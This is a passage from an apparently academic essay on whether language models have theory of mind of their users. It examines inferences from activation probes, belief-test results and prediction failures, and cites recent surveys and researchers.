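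Claims about theory of mind from 2026 still conflict. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) concludes that models have reached key developmental benchmarks on structured tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reports that reasoning makes models more robust on such tests, but notes that researchers still disagree about what success means. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October, treats the gap between what models predict and how they act as a deeper criticism than leaked test questions or shallow heuristics. Better test scores alone can't answer that criticism.

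### Three inferences with a missing premise

Even if a probe could read users' ages from a language model's activations with 95% accuracy, that wouldn't establish that the language model has a model of its user. The language model would also have to use this information, and its estimate would have to respond to facts about the individual user in ways that her group doesn't determine. Steering experiments can show that the language model uses the information, but not that its estimate responds to individual facts. To count as theory of mind, the information would also have to contribute to an estimate of what the user believes or wants.

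Accuracy can't fill these gaps. Riemer and colleagues note that a system can predict an agent perfectly by relying on something that merely correlates with what the agent is considering. Similarly, an "age" probe may be detecting talk of pensions. Westra's theory can't fill the gaps either, because it describes how people use labels in mindreading, and a model may use the same labels differently.

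A second inference is that a model that passes belief tests also tracks the beliefs of its actual users. This assumes that the model applies the same ability to the person typing, without being asked to, and uses the result in its reply. Hu and colleagues point out that readers expect a text to mention things for a reason, so a written story draws attention to details that an observer of the same scene might ignore. For example, a test story states that Sam can't see into the bag, whereas a user who wants her files deleted is unlikely to mention that she hasn't read the log.

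Suzgun and colleagues measured a gap between how models handle beliefs attributed to third parties and beliefs attributed to users. This is a further reason to doubt the assumption that a model that can track a character's beliefs will also track its user's. Spaulding's account suggests that people, too, don't always use an ability they have. Researchers could test the assumption by putting the same missed message into a story and a real request, then checking whether a model that predicts the character's mistake also prevents the user's.

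Poor predictions of individuals do not show that a model has no theory of mind, because someone with theory of mind might also predict poorly from the same information. The producer and the police officer both had theory of mind, and at least one of them was wrong about Garner. Most people might also fail to predict a stranger's opinion of hiring algorithms from personality and cognitive tests, so a fair comparison would have people predict the same answers from the same records. Even if people did better, it might be because they know more about how opinions go together, not because they reason better about beliefs.

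Poor prediction is stronger evidence against theory of mind when the person's belief and goal are known and together determine what the person will do. Suppose a model reads that Mary expects Fred at the meeting, can't stand him and avoids him whenever she can. It should predict that she will stay away. If it repeatedly predicts that she will attend, although it can correctly report her belief and her dislike, it is failing to use them together.
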